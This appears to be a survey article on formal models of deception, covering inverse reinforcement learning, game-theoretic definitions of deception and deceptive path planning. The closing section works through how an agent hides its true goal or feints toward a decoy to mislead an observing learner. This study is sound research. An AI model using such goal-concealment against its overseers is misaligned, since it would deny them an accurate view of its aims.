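# Formal models of deception by strategic agents in multi-agent learning

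## How a learner infers goals from behaviour

Formal models of deception use mathematics to describe situations in which a learner infers an agent's goal from its actions and responds to it. The agent knows its own goal and stands to gain if the learner gets it wrong. Either may be a human or a machine. Examples of learners include a card player reading an opponent, a shop that sets prices from a customer's past choices, and a program that defends a computer network against an intruder whose target it does not know. Multi-agent learning is the branch of machine learning that studies several such parties adapting to one another.

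Most of these models build on inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), a method for agents that are not trying to mislead anyone. IRL uses an agent's behaviour to infer its reward function, a numerical description of how much it wants each outcome. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) gave the standard statement of the problem, which is to extract a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. A deceptive agent breaks the assumption that the observed behaviour is optimal.

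### States, actions, rewards and policies

*A (Dis-)information Theory of Revealed and Unrevealed Preferences* (Alon, Schulz and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a colleague who walks three blocks to a fancy café although the office has a free coffee machine. An observer will guess that the colleague cares a good deal about coffee, because people seldom give up time or money for something they do not value.

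Researchers usually model such a situation as a Markov decision process. Its states are the colleague's possible circumstances, such as being at the desk, the machine or the café on a wet or dry day. Its actions are the choices available in each state, and a transition rule gives the probability of each next state after an action (the café may turn out to be shut). The reward function assigns numbers to outcomes and actions, such as 3 for a cup of good coffee, 1 for a cup from the machine and −1 for the walk. A policy specifies which action to take in each state, or the probability of taking each action. One policy is to walk to the café when it is dry and use the machine when it rains.

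Rewards arrive over time, so a sensible agent compares actions by their value, which is the immediate reward plus the reward the agent can expect afterwards if it keeps choosing well. Later rewards usually count for a little less. The value of action a in state s is usually written Q(s, a). With the numbers above, walking is worth 2 and the machine is worth 1, so the colleague walks.

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function from a policy, the reverse of planning, and the answer is seldom unique. A colleague who walks to a café might like the coffee, the fresh air or the barista, and any of these would produce the same walk. Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give a four-state example in which three quite different reward functions explain the same policy. They concluded that the learner should compute a probability for each candidate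 reward function instead of looking for a single one.

### Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning

The learner begins with a prior, the probabilities it assigns to reward functions before it observes any behaviour. The prior may be flat or reflect knowledge of the task. For tasks that involve reaching a destination, Ramachandran and Amir suggest a prior under which most states have low rewards and a few have high ones.

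Next the learner needs a likelihood: the probability that an agent with reward function R would take the action the learner has just seen. Ramachandran and Amir use

P(a | s, R) = exp(α · Q(s, a, R)) / Z

where Z is the sum of the same exponential over all the available actions, so that the probabilities add up to 1. This is the softmax rule, also known as Boltzmann rationality. Each extra unit of value multiplies an action's probability, relative to any alternative, by e^α. The number α measures how reliably the agent picks the better action. At α = 0 it chooses at random, and as α grows it almost always chooses the best. The rule has lasted: *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still adopts it as the standard model of a demonstrator's choices.

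Bayes' theorem then combines the two into a posterior, the learner's probabilities after the observation:

P(R | s, a) = P(a | s, R) · P(R) / (the same product summed over every candidate reward function)

Suppose the learner thinks two goals equally likely. If the colleague's goal is good coffee, walking to the café is worth 1 and using the machine is worth 0. If the goal is convenience, walking is worth 0 and the machine 1. Set α to 1. A colleague who wants good coffee walks with probability e/(e + 1), about 0.73, and one who wants convenience walks with probability 1/(e + 1), about 0.27. The learner sees the colleague walk. The posterior for good coffee is

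(0.5 × 0.73) / (0.5 × 0.73 + 0.5 × 0.27) = 0.73

The walk was worth one unit more under the goal of good coffee than under the goal of convenience, so observing it moved the learner from even odds to odds of e to 1, or nearly 3 to 1, in favour of good coffee. The posterior also depends on the values of the alternatives. If the machine were worth 0 under either goal, a colleague who wanted convenience would be indifferent and would walk half the time, and the same observation would raise the posterior probability of good coffee only to 0.59.

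Ramachandran and Amir assume that the agent tries to maximise its total reward and that its policy stays the same over time, whatever has happened earlier. The probability of a whole run of behaviour is therefore the product of the probabilities of its steps. A second walk raises the posterior to 0.88 and a third raises it to 0.95. A trip to the machine after a single walk returns it to 0.5.

Real problems have too many candidate reward functions for this arithmetic, so researchers sample from the posterior or approximate it in some other way. Ramachandran and Amir prove that a learner who wants to do well by the agent's own reward function should average the candidates, weighting each by its posterior probability, and then behave optimally for the average. In the coffee example, someone who is 73 per cent sure that the colleague prefers the café should fetch the coffee from there.

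Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, trace the exponential through econometric models in which the agent always takes its best option but counts private factors that an observer cannot see, such as a mood or a phone call to make on the way. If those factors follow the bell-like Gumbel (extreme value) distribution, the observer sees choices with exactly the softmax probabilities, and the logarithm of the ratio between two actions' probabilities is proportional to the difference in their values. Bayesian IRL attributes the same randomness to error by the agent. Both interpretations treat a departure from the best action as noise, so neither accounts for an agent that chooses to depart from it because of who is watching.

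### The sincerity assumption

The method therefore assumes that the agent acts on its true goal and does not plan around being watched. *Non-Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) states this assumption explicitly. The learner watches passively, while the agent behaves optimally in its own interest without knowing that anyone will later learn from its behaviour. Alon and colleagues call such an agent naive, and a learner that expects one is also naive, however refined its statistics.

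The assumption that observed agents are not trying to mislead the learner is often harmless. Rawat and Rust describe what they believe to be the largest published application of inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), in which Google researchers fitted a model with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24 per cent. Drivers have little reason to choose routes that would mislead such a model.

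Problems arise when the learner's response matters to the agent. In Alon and colleagues' coffee example, it matters little if a fellow enthusiast notices the walk, but it matters a lot if the person who notices can raise the price of the espresso. The value Q in the likelihood includes the reward from the coffee and the walk, but not the effect of what the watcher does next.

A seller who assumes that buyers behave sincerely can lose money when they feign disinterest. Suppose a keen buyer would pay 500,000 for a house and a lukewarm one 400,000, and that 85 per cent of viewers are keen. Without further information, the seller does best to ask 500,000, which brings in 425,000 on average, compared with a certain 400,000 at the lower price. But suppose the seller also watches how buyers react, expecting lukewarm buyers to shrug with probability 0.73 and keen ones with probability 0.27. After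 a shrug, the seller's probability that the buyer is keen falls from 0.85 to about 0.68. The average return from asking 500,000 then appears to be only about 338,000, so the seller cuts the price to 400,000. A keen buyer who foresees this shrugs and saves 100,000. Once buyers of both kinds shrug, a shrug gives no information about which kind a buyer is, and the correct posterior remains 0.85. A seller who keeps cutting the price earns 25,000 less per viewing, on average, than one who ignores the shrug.

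The seller's mistake was to apply Bayes' theorem with a likelihood that describes buyers who have no seller to worry about. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) notes that an agent's behaviour depends on the parties it deals with as well as on its own reward. A learner whose likelihood leaves out those parties will misinterpret that behaviour.

### When the agent wants to be understood

Sincerity can fail even without a conflict of interest, because someone who wants to be understood also plans around the observer. *Showing versus Doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2026; first presented in 2016) models this with a demonstrator who imagines an observer that runs Bayesian IRL and expects plain "doing". The demonstrator chooses each course of action with a probability that rises with the posterior this observer would give to the true reward function.

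The researchers tested the model on people who moved across a grid with three possible goals. Some participants were doing the task and earned a bonus for reaching the right goal. Others were showing it and earned a bonus based on how well a partner did after seeing their moves. For each goal they scored, the researchers counted how often in three trials a participant took the route that distinguished it from its neighbours. The average was 1.05 for people doing the task and 1.82 for people showing it, even though reaching the goal would have revealed it in either case. In a second experiment, participants lost points on some coloured tiles, while others were safe. People doing the task went straight to the end. People showing it wandered over the safe colours, lingered on them and looped back and forth at their borders. A standard IRL algorithm benefited from learning on these demonstrations,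 but the loops would look like incompetence to an observer who assumed the person was only doing the task.

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models goal inference as a game between a human, who is the agent, and a robot, which is the learner. A parameter θ, drawn at random, fixes the reward function. Both players know the prior over θ, but only the human sees its value. In each round both act, see each other's action, and receive the same reward, which depends on θ. The robot aims from the start to maximise the human's reward, but is unsure what that reward is. It does not adopt the human's desires as its own, so a human's wish for coffee should not make the robot want coffee. Because the reward is shared, the human benefits from teaching and the robot from learning, without a separate bonus for either. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues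 also prove that the robot can act optimally while remembering only its posterior over θ and the current state.

Their smallest example shows why a sincere human is not the best partner. A human and a robot make paperclips and staples. A paperclip is worth θ, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and a staple is worth 1 − θ. The human makes two items while the robot watches, then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose θ = 0.49, a very slight preference for staples. A sincere human makes two staples, worth 1.02. The robot concludes that θ is below 0.5, guesses 0.25, and makes 90 staples, worth 45.9. If the human instead makes one of each, the immediate reward drops by 0.02 to 1.00, but the robot then makes 50 of each, worth 50, which is about 4 more than the 90 staples.

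In general, making one of each gives a total of 51 and making two staples gives 92(1 − θ), so the balanced choice is better when θ exceeds 41/92, or about 0.446. By symmetry, it stops being the best choice at 51/92. A sincere human makes one of each only when θ is exactly 0.5. If θ were 0.49 and the human made one of each, a robot that assumed the human was sincere would wrongly conclude that θ is 0.5, but both would be better off than if the human had chosen sincerely.

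Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this on a navigation task with 500 randomly drawn reward functions. On every measure, a robot running ordinary IRL learned more from demonstrations the human had shaped to help it learn than from sincere ones. It did best when it expected the human to be a little noisy, because a robot that expected flawless behaviour could not distinguish between the many reward functions that share one optimal path. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) solves larger versions of the problem and finds the same division of labour, in which the human teaches and the robot interprets the behaviour as teaching.

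Inferring goals is still hard when the two parties share the same interests. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study a repeated game in which every human action both earns reward and sends a signal, and the parties start with no common code. Their efficient algorithms achieve, in the long run, at least 1 − 1/e (about 63 per cent) of the reward of the best joint plan. They prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share unless RP = NP, which would mean that fast randomised algorithms exist for a huge class of problems that computer scientists believe to be hard.

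### Games in which the interests differ

Unlike sincere IRL, cooperative IRL assumes that the agent knows it is being observed and that the learner knows the agent knows. It also assumes that the two share a goal. Models of deception keep the rest of this structure but drop the assumption of a shared goal. Zhang and colleagues, for example, give the learner the exact opposite of the agent's reward. Many situations fall between these extremes. *Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning of Interaction Scenarios via Bi-level Optimization* (Mao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) mentions a car and a pedestrian at a crossing, who both want to avoid a collision but are otherwise heading to different places.

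Four terms from game theory recur in these models. In a game with private types, a player has a characteristic, called its type, that the others cannot see and that is drawn at random from a prior everybody knows. The type is keen or lukewarm in the house sale, and θ in cooperative IRL. The agent's strategy specifies what each type will do, and the learner's strategy specifies how to respond to each thing it might see. The agent reveals its type, at least in part, when different types play differently, and conceals it when all types play the same way.

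In a zero-sum game, one player's gain equals the other's loss. Haggling over the price of a house is zero-sum once both sides have settled on a sale, because every pound the buyer saves is a pound less for the seller. The sale as a whole is not zero-sum, because both sides are better off than with no deal if the price falls between their valuations.

An equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no player gains by deviating alone. In the house example, both kinds of buyer shrug and the seller asks 500,000 whatever the buyer does. Asking 500,000 brings the seller 425,000 on average, more than the certain 400,000 from the lower price. No buyer can change the price by behaving differently, so the keen buyers gain nothing by hiding their interest. If only half the buyers had been keen, asking 500,000 would have brought in 250,000 on average, so the seller would have asked 400,000 and each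 keen buyer would have saved 100,000 by shrugging.

In a Stackelberg game, a leader commits to a strategy, and a follower sees the commitment and responds to it. A seller who advertises a fixed price is a leader, and buyers can show their enthusiasm without raising the price because the seller has committed not to use that information. Being able to commit does not hurt the leader, provided the follower settles ties in the leader's favour, since the leader can always commit to the strategy it would have played in equilibrium. When the players share a reward, the order of moves hardly matters, because the best equilibrium is also the best commitment for either player, as Ananthakrishnan and colleagues note. When their interests are opposed, the order matters a great deal, especially if the learner leads and bases its commitment on what it believes the agent wants, because the agent then has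 a strong reason to manipulate that belief.

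## What counts as deception in a formal model

Researchers have proposed several formal definitions of deception, which differ on cases where the receiver is not fooled. A keen buyer who feigns indifference to lower the price of a house clearly deceives a seller who believes the act. It is less clear whether the buyer deceives a seller who ignores the act, knowing that every buyer does the same.

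Most formal models of deception start from philosophy. *The formal-logical characterisation of lies, deception, and associated notions* (Heidenreich, 2016) collects the conditions that most philosophers accept. Deceivers must intend to mislead somebody, must not believe what they want that person to believe, must supply some evidence for it, and must succeed. A salesman who lies about a parquet floor to a skilled carpenter does not deceive the carpenter, who can see what the floor is worth. Deception can also happen without words, as when a novice salesman misleads a customer about his experience by dressing like a veteran. A formal model has to restate these conditions in terms of actions, payoffs and probabilities.

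### Intention and false belief

*Defining Deception in Structural Causal Games* (Ward, Toni and Belardinelli, 2023) stays closest to philosophers' accounts of deception. A structural causal game is a game drawn as a diagram. Some nodes stand for chance events, such as an agent's type, and others for decisions and payoffs. Arrows show what depends on what, and what each player can see before deciding. A researcher can use the diagram to answer "what if" questions, for example by adding an arrow that lets a player see something hidden from it in the original game and then working out what the player would do.

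In this definition, an agent deceives a learner about a proposition φ if

1. the agent intends to bring about the learner's decision;
2. the learner believes φ, and φ is false;
3. the agent does not believe φ.

Belief and intention are both defined by behaviour here. An agent believes φ if it acts as though it knew φ was true and would have acted differently had it known φ was false. An agent intends to influence something if it made its choice in order to have that influence, so that it would have chosen differently had the effect already been certain.

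Ward and colleagues illustrate this with a defender (the agent) and an attacker (the learner). The defender is strong with probability 0.9 and weak with probability 0.1, and only the defender knows which. It either defends its position or retreats. The attacker sees the defender's action and decides whether to attack, earning 1 for attacking a weak defender or leaving a strong one alone, and 0 otherwise. The defender earns 2 for avoiding an attack, plus 1 for defending when strong or retreating when weak.

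In one equilibrium the defender always defends, and the attacker attacks only after a retreat. A weak defender earns 2 by defending but would earn only 1 by retreating, because the attacker would then attack. Since both types defend, the attacker learns nothing from seeing a defence. It stays away because that is the right choice nine times in ten.

Suppose the defender is weak. The attacker stays away, as it would if it knew the defender was strong, but it would have attacked if it had known the defender was weak. It therefore falsely believes that the defender is strong, so clause 2 holds. If the attacker had been certain to stay away regardless, the weak defender would have retreated and earned 3. It defended in order to prevent the attack, so clause 1 holds. The defender defends whatever its type, so its behaviour does not respond to the proposition "the defender is strong". By the behavioural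 test, the defender therefore does not believe that proposition, which satisfies the last condition of the definition.

The test for belief has some odd results. A strong defender does not "believe" that it is strong either, because it would have defended anyway. This does not matter in the example, because the attacker's belief is true when the defender is strong. A bigger problem is that the attacker counts as fully believing that the defender is strong when the probability of that is only 0.9, and would even at 0.51. Ward and colleagues accept that a player's behaviour may not be enough to determine what it believes or intends, and that treating belief as all-or-nothing may measure deception less precisely than a continuous quantity would.

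Researchers can apply the definition to computer programs without deciding whether programs have thoughts, and a computer can check whether a program meets it. Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, take the same three clauses from a longer paper by Ward, Everitt, Toni and Belardinelli. Their algorithm checks every possible starting condition of a small game and reports whether the agent deceives in any of them. They warn that this exhaustive search might become impractical in larger games.

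### Signals that mislead and pay

Definitions of deception that require intention are a poor fit for insects. A female *Photuris* firefly can copy the mating signal of another genus, lure in a male and eat him, without any plan about what the male will believe. In 2010 the philosopher Brian Skyrms proposed a definition that covers such cases. Fallis and Lewis examine it in detail in *Toward a Formal Analysis of Deceptive Signaling*.

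In Skyrms's game, a sender (the agent) knows the state of the world and sends a signal to a receiver (the learner), who then acts. A signal carries information if it changes the learner's probabilities. It is misleading if it lowers the probability of the true state or raises the probability of a false one. Skyrms calls a misleading signal deceptive if the agent sends it systematically and this leaves the agent better off and the learner worse off than if the learner had known the true state.

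Fallis and Lewis accept the outline but think the details classify too much as deception. In one of their examples, the females of a simple species are equally likely to be land-dwelling, amphibious or aquatic, and a male must choose where to mate without knowing which kind he has met. Land-dwelling and amphibious females both get their highest payoff, 10, on the beach, where the male gets 8. He would get 10 on dry land with a land-dweller or in water with an amphibian, but the female would then get only 2.

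Suppose the land-dwelling and amphibious females send one signal and the aquatic females another. A male who receives the first signal gives the two possible kinds probability ½ each and goes to the beach. By Skyrms's test, an amphibious female has deceived him. Her signal raised the probability of something false, that she is a land-dweller, from ⅓ to ½, and she earns 10 instead of 2 while he earns 8 instead of 10. Fallis and Lewis reply that the male has only ruled out a false possibility, that she is aquatic. Someone who looks for a ball under one of three cups and finds nothing also raises the probability of each remaining cup from ⅓ to ½, but has not been misled.

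They propose that a signal misleads only if it makes the learner's probabilities less accurate overall. Their next example meets this stricter definition. Each of the two kinds now sends its own signal with probability 7/9 and the other's with probability 2/9. When an amphibious female sends the land-dweller's signal, the male's probability that she is amphibious falls from ⅓ to 2/9, and his probability that she is a land-dweller rises to 7/9. He still does best on the beach, where he earns 8 on average, compared with about 7.8 on land. The females still earn 10, and no player can gain by changing strategy alone, so misleading signals can persist in equilibrium.

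Fallis and Lewis also object to Skyrms's test of benefit, which is meant to replace intention by explaining why the agent sends the signal. In another of their games, an agent earns 4 by misleading the learner, compared with 0 if the learner were fully informed. But it would have earned 12 by sending a different signal that misled nobody. Natural selection or learning would gradually eliminate the misleading signal, so the learner's error looks like an accident. They drop the requirement that the learner be worse off, because it doesn't explain why the signal is sent and would exclude white lies.

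Once the males' responses have adjusted to the mimics, the firefly's signal raises the probability of a mate and the probability of a predator in the same proportion, and rules out only the possibility that neither is there. Fallis and Lewis conclude that, under their version, the signal is then sneaky but not deceptive, although they admit that it seems deceptive. Martínez, in *Deception as cooperation*, objects to the functional approach on different grounds, giving cases of perfectly cooperative signalling that Skyrms's definition would class as deceptive.

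The functional approach has nonetheless spread to work on AI. In *AI Deception*, Chen, Fang and colleagues (2025) also leave out intention, but they compare the learner's belief with the agent's belief rather than the facts. They call a signal deceptive if the learner's belief differs from the agent's, the learner responds reasonably to that belief, and the response benefits or could benefit the agent. Suppose a seller thinks the roof leaks and persuades a buyer that it is sound. If the roof is sound, this is deception for Chen and colleagues but not for Ward and colleagues, whose second clause requires the buyer's belief to be false.

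### The learner's loss

Abdulhai, Caroll and colleagues (2024), in *Defining Deception in Decision Making*, define deception by what it costs the learner. Their example is a seller who describes a house to a buyer, who must decide whether to arrange a viewing. For a given true state of the world, the loss is

loss = (learner's expected reward if it acts on its prior) − (learner's expected reward if it acts on its beliefs after the agent's messages)

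with both terms added up over the steps of the interaction. The agent is deceptive if the loss is positive, altruistic if it is negative and neutral if it is zero. (The formula as printed subtracts the other way round, but the explanation beside it leaves no doubt about the meaning.) The question is whether the learner would have done better never to have met the agent.

Suppose a viewing takes time that a buyer values at 1 and is worth 3 to the buyer only if the house has a garage, which the buyer thinks has a probability of 0.2. The expected value of a viewing is then 0.6 − 1 = −0.4, so the buyer stays at home. If the seller falsely mentions a garage and the buyer comes, the buyer loses 1. Some models separately measure the deceiving agent's gain as a deception bonus over the best strategy it could have announced in advance.

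The "reward" in the formula can be material, or it can be the accuracy of the learner's beliefs. To test which version matches ordinary judgement, the researchers had fifty people rate the deceptiveness of conversations from 1 to 5. In the house sale, the ratings had a correlation of 0.34 with material loss, 0.67 with loss of accuracy, and 0.70 with a combination of the two fitted by regression. The combination reached only 0.37 for a consultation with a nutritionist and 0.48 for small talk between colleagues. People's sense of deception therefore followed false belief more closely than material harm, but neither explained it well outside the house sale.

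Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025) later focused more on belief in *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL*. They consider a measure, also called regret, that adds up how far each message shifts the learner's beliefs, and point out that it treats a shift towards the truth like a shift away from it. Their replacement, belief misalignment, is the gap between the learner's beliefs and the true state. It agreed with human judgements better than any of the existing measures they tried, and they used it to train language models to deceive less.

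### Hard cases

The three main definitions give different verdicts on some familiar situations.

| Case | Ward and colleagues | Skyrms | Abdulhai and colleagues, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A poker bluff that works | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the opponent would otherwise have stayed in and won |
| Silence that leaves a false belief in place | Yes, if its purpose was to secure the decision | No | No |
| A true but misleading remark | Yes, if intended | Yes, if the agent gains at the learner's expense | Yes, if the learner ends up worse off |
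| An honest mistake that harms the learner | No | No, unless the agent systematically gains | Yes |
| A random mixture of honesty and disguise | Yes, when the disguise works | Yes, when the disguise misleads | Depends on the average result |

Suppose a poker player with a poor hand bets heavily and an opponent with a better hand folds. The opponent has acted as though the player's hand were strong, and would have called had they known it was weak. Fallis and Lewis note that the bet need not convince the opponent, because a little doubt may be enough to make them fold. If the opponent calls, the bet was not deceptive under Ward and colleagues' test, even though it may have changed the opponent's probabilities by the same amount, because the test requires a change large enough to alter the opponent's decision.

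The definitions disagree most about silence. Suppose a seller does not mention the noisy neighbours, and the buyer, who had assumed that the street was quiet, makes an offer. If the silence leaves the buyer's probabilities unchanged, it carries no information in Skyrms's sense and so cannot mislead. It also causes no loss, because the buyer does what was best under the prior. Ward and colleagues' definition can still apply if the seller would have mentioned the neighbours had the offer been certain anyway. Their leading example of deception, a defender who always defends, is similar. The attacker's probability that the defender is strong stays at 0.9, so the example is not deception under Skyrms's definition or the loss definition.

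An earlier paper by the same researchers, *A Causal Perspective on AI Deception in Games* (Ward, Toni and Belardinelli, 2022), covers silence more directly. It defines an incentive to deceive without using belief or intention. Roughly, the agent's influence on the learner's decision must depend on the learner not observing some variable, and the learner must act differently than it would if it observed that variable. This includes lies of omission. Ward, Toni and Belardinelli prove that no agent can have such an incentive about something the learner observes.

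Sobel (2019), in *Lying and Deception in Games*, offers another way to judge silence, calling an action deceptive if some other available action would have brought the learner's beliefs closer to the truth. When there are only two states, "closer" just means a higher probability for the true one. The weak defender deceives the attacker, because a retreat would have revealed its weakness. Sobel prefers this test to a comparison with the prior partly because it always leaves the agent some way to avoid deceiving. The standard is demanding, since a seller who reveals half of a house's defects still deceives if full disclosure was possible, even though the buyer is better informed than before. Fallis and Lewis would call that keeping the buyer in the dark, which they distinguish from deception.

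All three definitions can count a true but misleading remark as deception, because none of them depends on whether the words were true. Heidenreich's salesman, for example, correctly says that the parquet shines brightly, hoping the customer will infer that it is of high quality. Conversely, if every seller exaggerates and every buyer allows for it, Sobel counts the exaggerations as lies, since they are false by the accepted meaning of the words, but not as deception, because the buyers end up with accurate beliefs.

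Ward and colleagues give two examples of honest mistakes. In the first, one submarine sends another the true location of a minefield, but noise garbles the message. The sender did not intend the false belief, so it did not deceive. In the second, a tennis umpire whose view of the ball is 99 per cent accurate sincerely calls a ball in when it was out. The umpire intended the player to believe the call but believed it too, so clause 3 fails. The loss formula has no term for what the agent intended or believed, so a seller who honestly misremembers a garage scores the same as one who invents it.

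The loss definition handles randomised strategies poorly because it averages over the agent's possible messages. For example, an intruder might attack a network openly half the time and otherwise pose as an ordinary user, against a defender that by default admits everyone. When the intruder attacks openly, the defender shuts it out and is better off than if it had acted on its prior. When the intruder poses, the defender admits it, as it would have by default. The defender therefore gains on average from the intruder's behaviour, so the definition classes the intruder as altruistic.

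### Deceiving a learner that knows the strategy

A more general objection to speaking of deception at all in these games is that, in equilibrium, the learner knows how each type behaves and applies Bayes' theorem correctly, so it is hard to see how anyone could fool it. Sobel reports that the economists Kartik, Ottaviani and Squintani hold this view and regard false beliefs as "clearly incompatible with traditional equilibrium analysis".

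Take a defender that must decide whether to give new users access to a network. One user in five is hostile, so the prior probability of a hostile type is 0.20. Friendly users always behave in a friendly way. Hostile users imitate them half the time and otherwise attack openly. Friendly behaviour then has probability 0.80 + 0.20 × 0.5 = 0.90, of which hostile users account for 0.10. After friendly behaviour, the posterior probability that the user is hostile is 0.10/0.90, or 0.11. After an open attack it is 1. The average posterior is

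0.90 × 0.11 + 0.10 × 1 = 0.20

which is exactly the prior. This is true for any strategy. Bayes' theorem states that P(m) · P(t | m) = P(t) · P(m | t), where t is a type and m is something the learner might observe. Add up both sides over every possible m. The left side becomes the average posterior. The right side becomes P(t), because the probabilities of everything type t might do add up to 1. An agent therefore cannot shift the average belief of a learner that knows its strategy.

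Deception can shift the average belief of a naive learner. Suppose a defender expects hostile users always to attack openly. Its belief that a user is hostile drops to 0 after friendly behaviour and rises to 1 after an attack. If it sees friendly behaviour 90% of the time and attacks 10% of the time, its average posterior is 0.90 × 0 + 0.10 × 1 = 0.10, half the true share of hostile users, which is 0.20.

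A defender that knows the user's strategy does better than the equation alone suggests. When the user is hostile, the defender's posterior probability of hostility is 0.11 half the time and 1 the other half, which averages about 0.56, above the prior of 0.20. When the user is friendly, the posterior is always 0.11, which is also closer to the truth than the prior. In general, when t is the true type, the average posterior for t is P(t) multiplied by the sum over m of P(m | t)²/P(m). The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality implies that this sum is at least 1, so for a learner that knows the strategy, the average probability it gives the true type is at least the prior.

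But in one case in ten, the user is hostile and imitates a friendly one, and the defender's belief that the user is hostile falls from 0.20 to 0.11, away from the truth. The defender reasons correctly and knows that some friendly-looking users are hostile, but it cannot tell which.

These numbers can come from an equilibrium. Suppose the defender gains 1 by admitting a friendly user, loses 8 by admitting a hostile one, and gets 0 by refusing. Based on its prior alone, the defender would refuse everyone, since admitting a user would have an expected value of 0.8 − 1.6 = −0.8. After friendly behaviour, the expected gain and loss are equal, so the defender is willing to admit such users half the time. Suppose also that a hostile user gets 1 from an open attack, 2 from being admitted and 0 from being refused. Imitating a friendly user then also yields 1 on average, so hostile users have no reason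 to change how often they imitate. Friendly users want access, so they have no reason to misbehave.

In this equilibrium, the defender loses an expected 0.5 × 0.5 × 8 = 2 when it meets a hostile user, compared with refusing everyone, so hostile users deceive it under the loss definition. It gains an expected 0.5 when it meets a friendly user. Weighted by how common the two types are, the loss and the gain are both 0.4 and cancel out. A learner that knows the agent's strategy can never lose, on average over types, by observing the agent, because it can always ignore what it sees.

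The example also shows how coarse the behavioural test of belief can be. The defender's probability that a friendly-looking user is hostile is always 0.11. Yet the test, read literally, implies that the defender believes the user is friendly when it randomly chooses to admit them, and hostile when it randomly chooses to refuse.

Sobel concludes that deception can occur in equilibrium. A rational learner "is not deceived 'on average'", but in particular cases the agent can leave it with worse beliefs and lead it to a worse decision. Even a learner that knows this may do best to listen. In a game from Sahbane and colleagues, the agent sees a number that is equally likely to be 0, 1 or 2 and reports a number to the learner, who bets on what the agent saw. One time in ten, the agent gains by reporting the wrong number, and does so. The learner still does best to bet on the reported number every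 time, since that wins nine times in ten and a guess wins one time in three.

In equilibrium, "deception" can describe what happens to a learner's belief on a particular occasion, but not a systematic error in its beliefs. Whether a signal counts as deceptive also depends on what it is compared with. In the house sale where half the buyers are keen and every buyer shrugs, the shrug does not change the seller's belief, and the seller would have asked the lower price on the prior alone. There is therefore no deception under Skyrms's definition or the loss definition. If a show of enthusiasm would have raised the price, there is deception under Sobel's definition. There is also deception under Ward and colleagues' definition, because the keen buyer shrugged to make the seller act as though the buyer were lukewarm, and the seller did. When 85 per cent of buyers are keen, the seller asks the higher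 price and so acts as though every buyer were keen. The seller is then wrong only about the lukewarm buyers, whose shrugs were sincere.

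## Hiding a goal from a learner that takes behaviour at face value

The house seller who cut the price after every shrug used a fixed rule to draw conclusions from buyers' behaviour. An agent that knows such a rule can work out in advance what the learner will believe after any course of action. The agent can then treat the learner's belief as another variable to steer, like its own position. Because the learner's rule doesn't change, the agent faces an ordinary single-agent planning problem.

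Most research on this problem concerns travel to a destination. A sincere traveller takes a short route, so a learner can judge each possible destination by how many steps the traveller would have wasted if it were heading there.

### Hiding the true goal and showing a false one

The military theorists Bell and Whaley divided deception into dissimulation, which hides the truth, and simulation, which shows something false. Masters and Sardina applied the distinction to route planning in *Deceptive Path-Planning* (2017). According to the summary of that work in *Deceptive Reinforcement Learning for Privacy-Preserving Planning* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2021), a step is deceptive if the learner then considers some false goal at least as probable as the true one. Every route has a last deceptive point, even if that is the starting point. Masters and Sardina also showed that within a certain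 radius of the goal, deception stops being worthwhile and the agent should head straight to the goal.

Suppose an agent starts at (0, 0) on a grid and moves one square at a time, up, down, left or right. Its true goal is at (4, 6) and there is a decoy at (−4, 6), so both are 10 steps away. The learner starts with even odds, and its probability for each goal is proportional to

exp(−steps wasted if that were the goal)

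where the wasted steps are those taken so far, plus those still needed, minus 10.

An agent that goes right at once reveals its goal. Its first step wastes nothing if it is heading for the true goal but wastes two steps if it is heading for the decoy, so the learner's probability for the true goal rises to 1/(1 + e⁻²), or 0.88. A second step to the right raises it to 0.98.

If the agent goes straight up instead, each of its first six steps brings it closer to both goals, so the learner's belief stays at 0.5. Only the seventh step, to the right, reveals the destination. Hiding the goal for six steps does not lengthen the route, which still takes 10. This is one of 210 shortest routes to the true goal, so a sincere agent might have chosen it by chance.

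To suggest the decoy, the agent has to take a longer path. If it steps left first, then goes up six and right five, it reaches the true goal in 12 steps instead of 10. The first step adds two steps to the route to the true goal and none to the route to the decoy, so the learner's probability for the decoy rises to 0.88 and stays there until the agent turns back. At (0, 6) the learner considers both goals equally likely again, and after the next step to the right it gives the true goal a probability of 0.88.

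| Route | Steps | Belief in the decoy after six steps | Steps left after the last deceptive point | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right, then up | 10 | almost 0 | 10 | −0.97 |
| Up, then right | 10 | 0.50 | 4 | −0.37 |
| Left, up, then right | 12 | 0.88 | 4 | +0.13 |

The score in the last column is the learner's probability for the most likely false goal minus its probability for the true one, averaged over the steps. Liu and colleagues take this score from Masters and Sardina. The feint scores higher than going straight up, although both routes have the same last deceptive point and give the learner the same four steps of warning.

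Whether the feint is worth two extra steps depends on what the learner does with its belief. Suppose the learner is a guard who starts midway between the goals, four steps from each. After every step the agent takes, the guard moves one step towards the goal it thinks more likely, or waits if it thinks both equally likely. If the agent goes right at once, the guard reaches the true goal long before the agent does. If the agent goes straight up first, the guard is one step short when the agent arrives. After a feint, the guard has gone to the decoy and is five steps short. But if the guard had started six steps from each goal, going straight up would already have left it three steps short, and the feint would have wasted two steps.

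Exaggerating the feint brings diminishing returns. Taking two steps to the left lengthens the path by four steps and raises the learner's belief in the decoy from 0.88 to 0.98. A guard who heads for whichever goal seems more likely would go to the decoy at either level of belief.

### The deceptive Markov decision process

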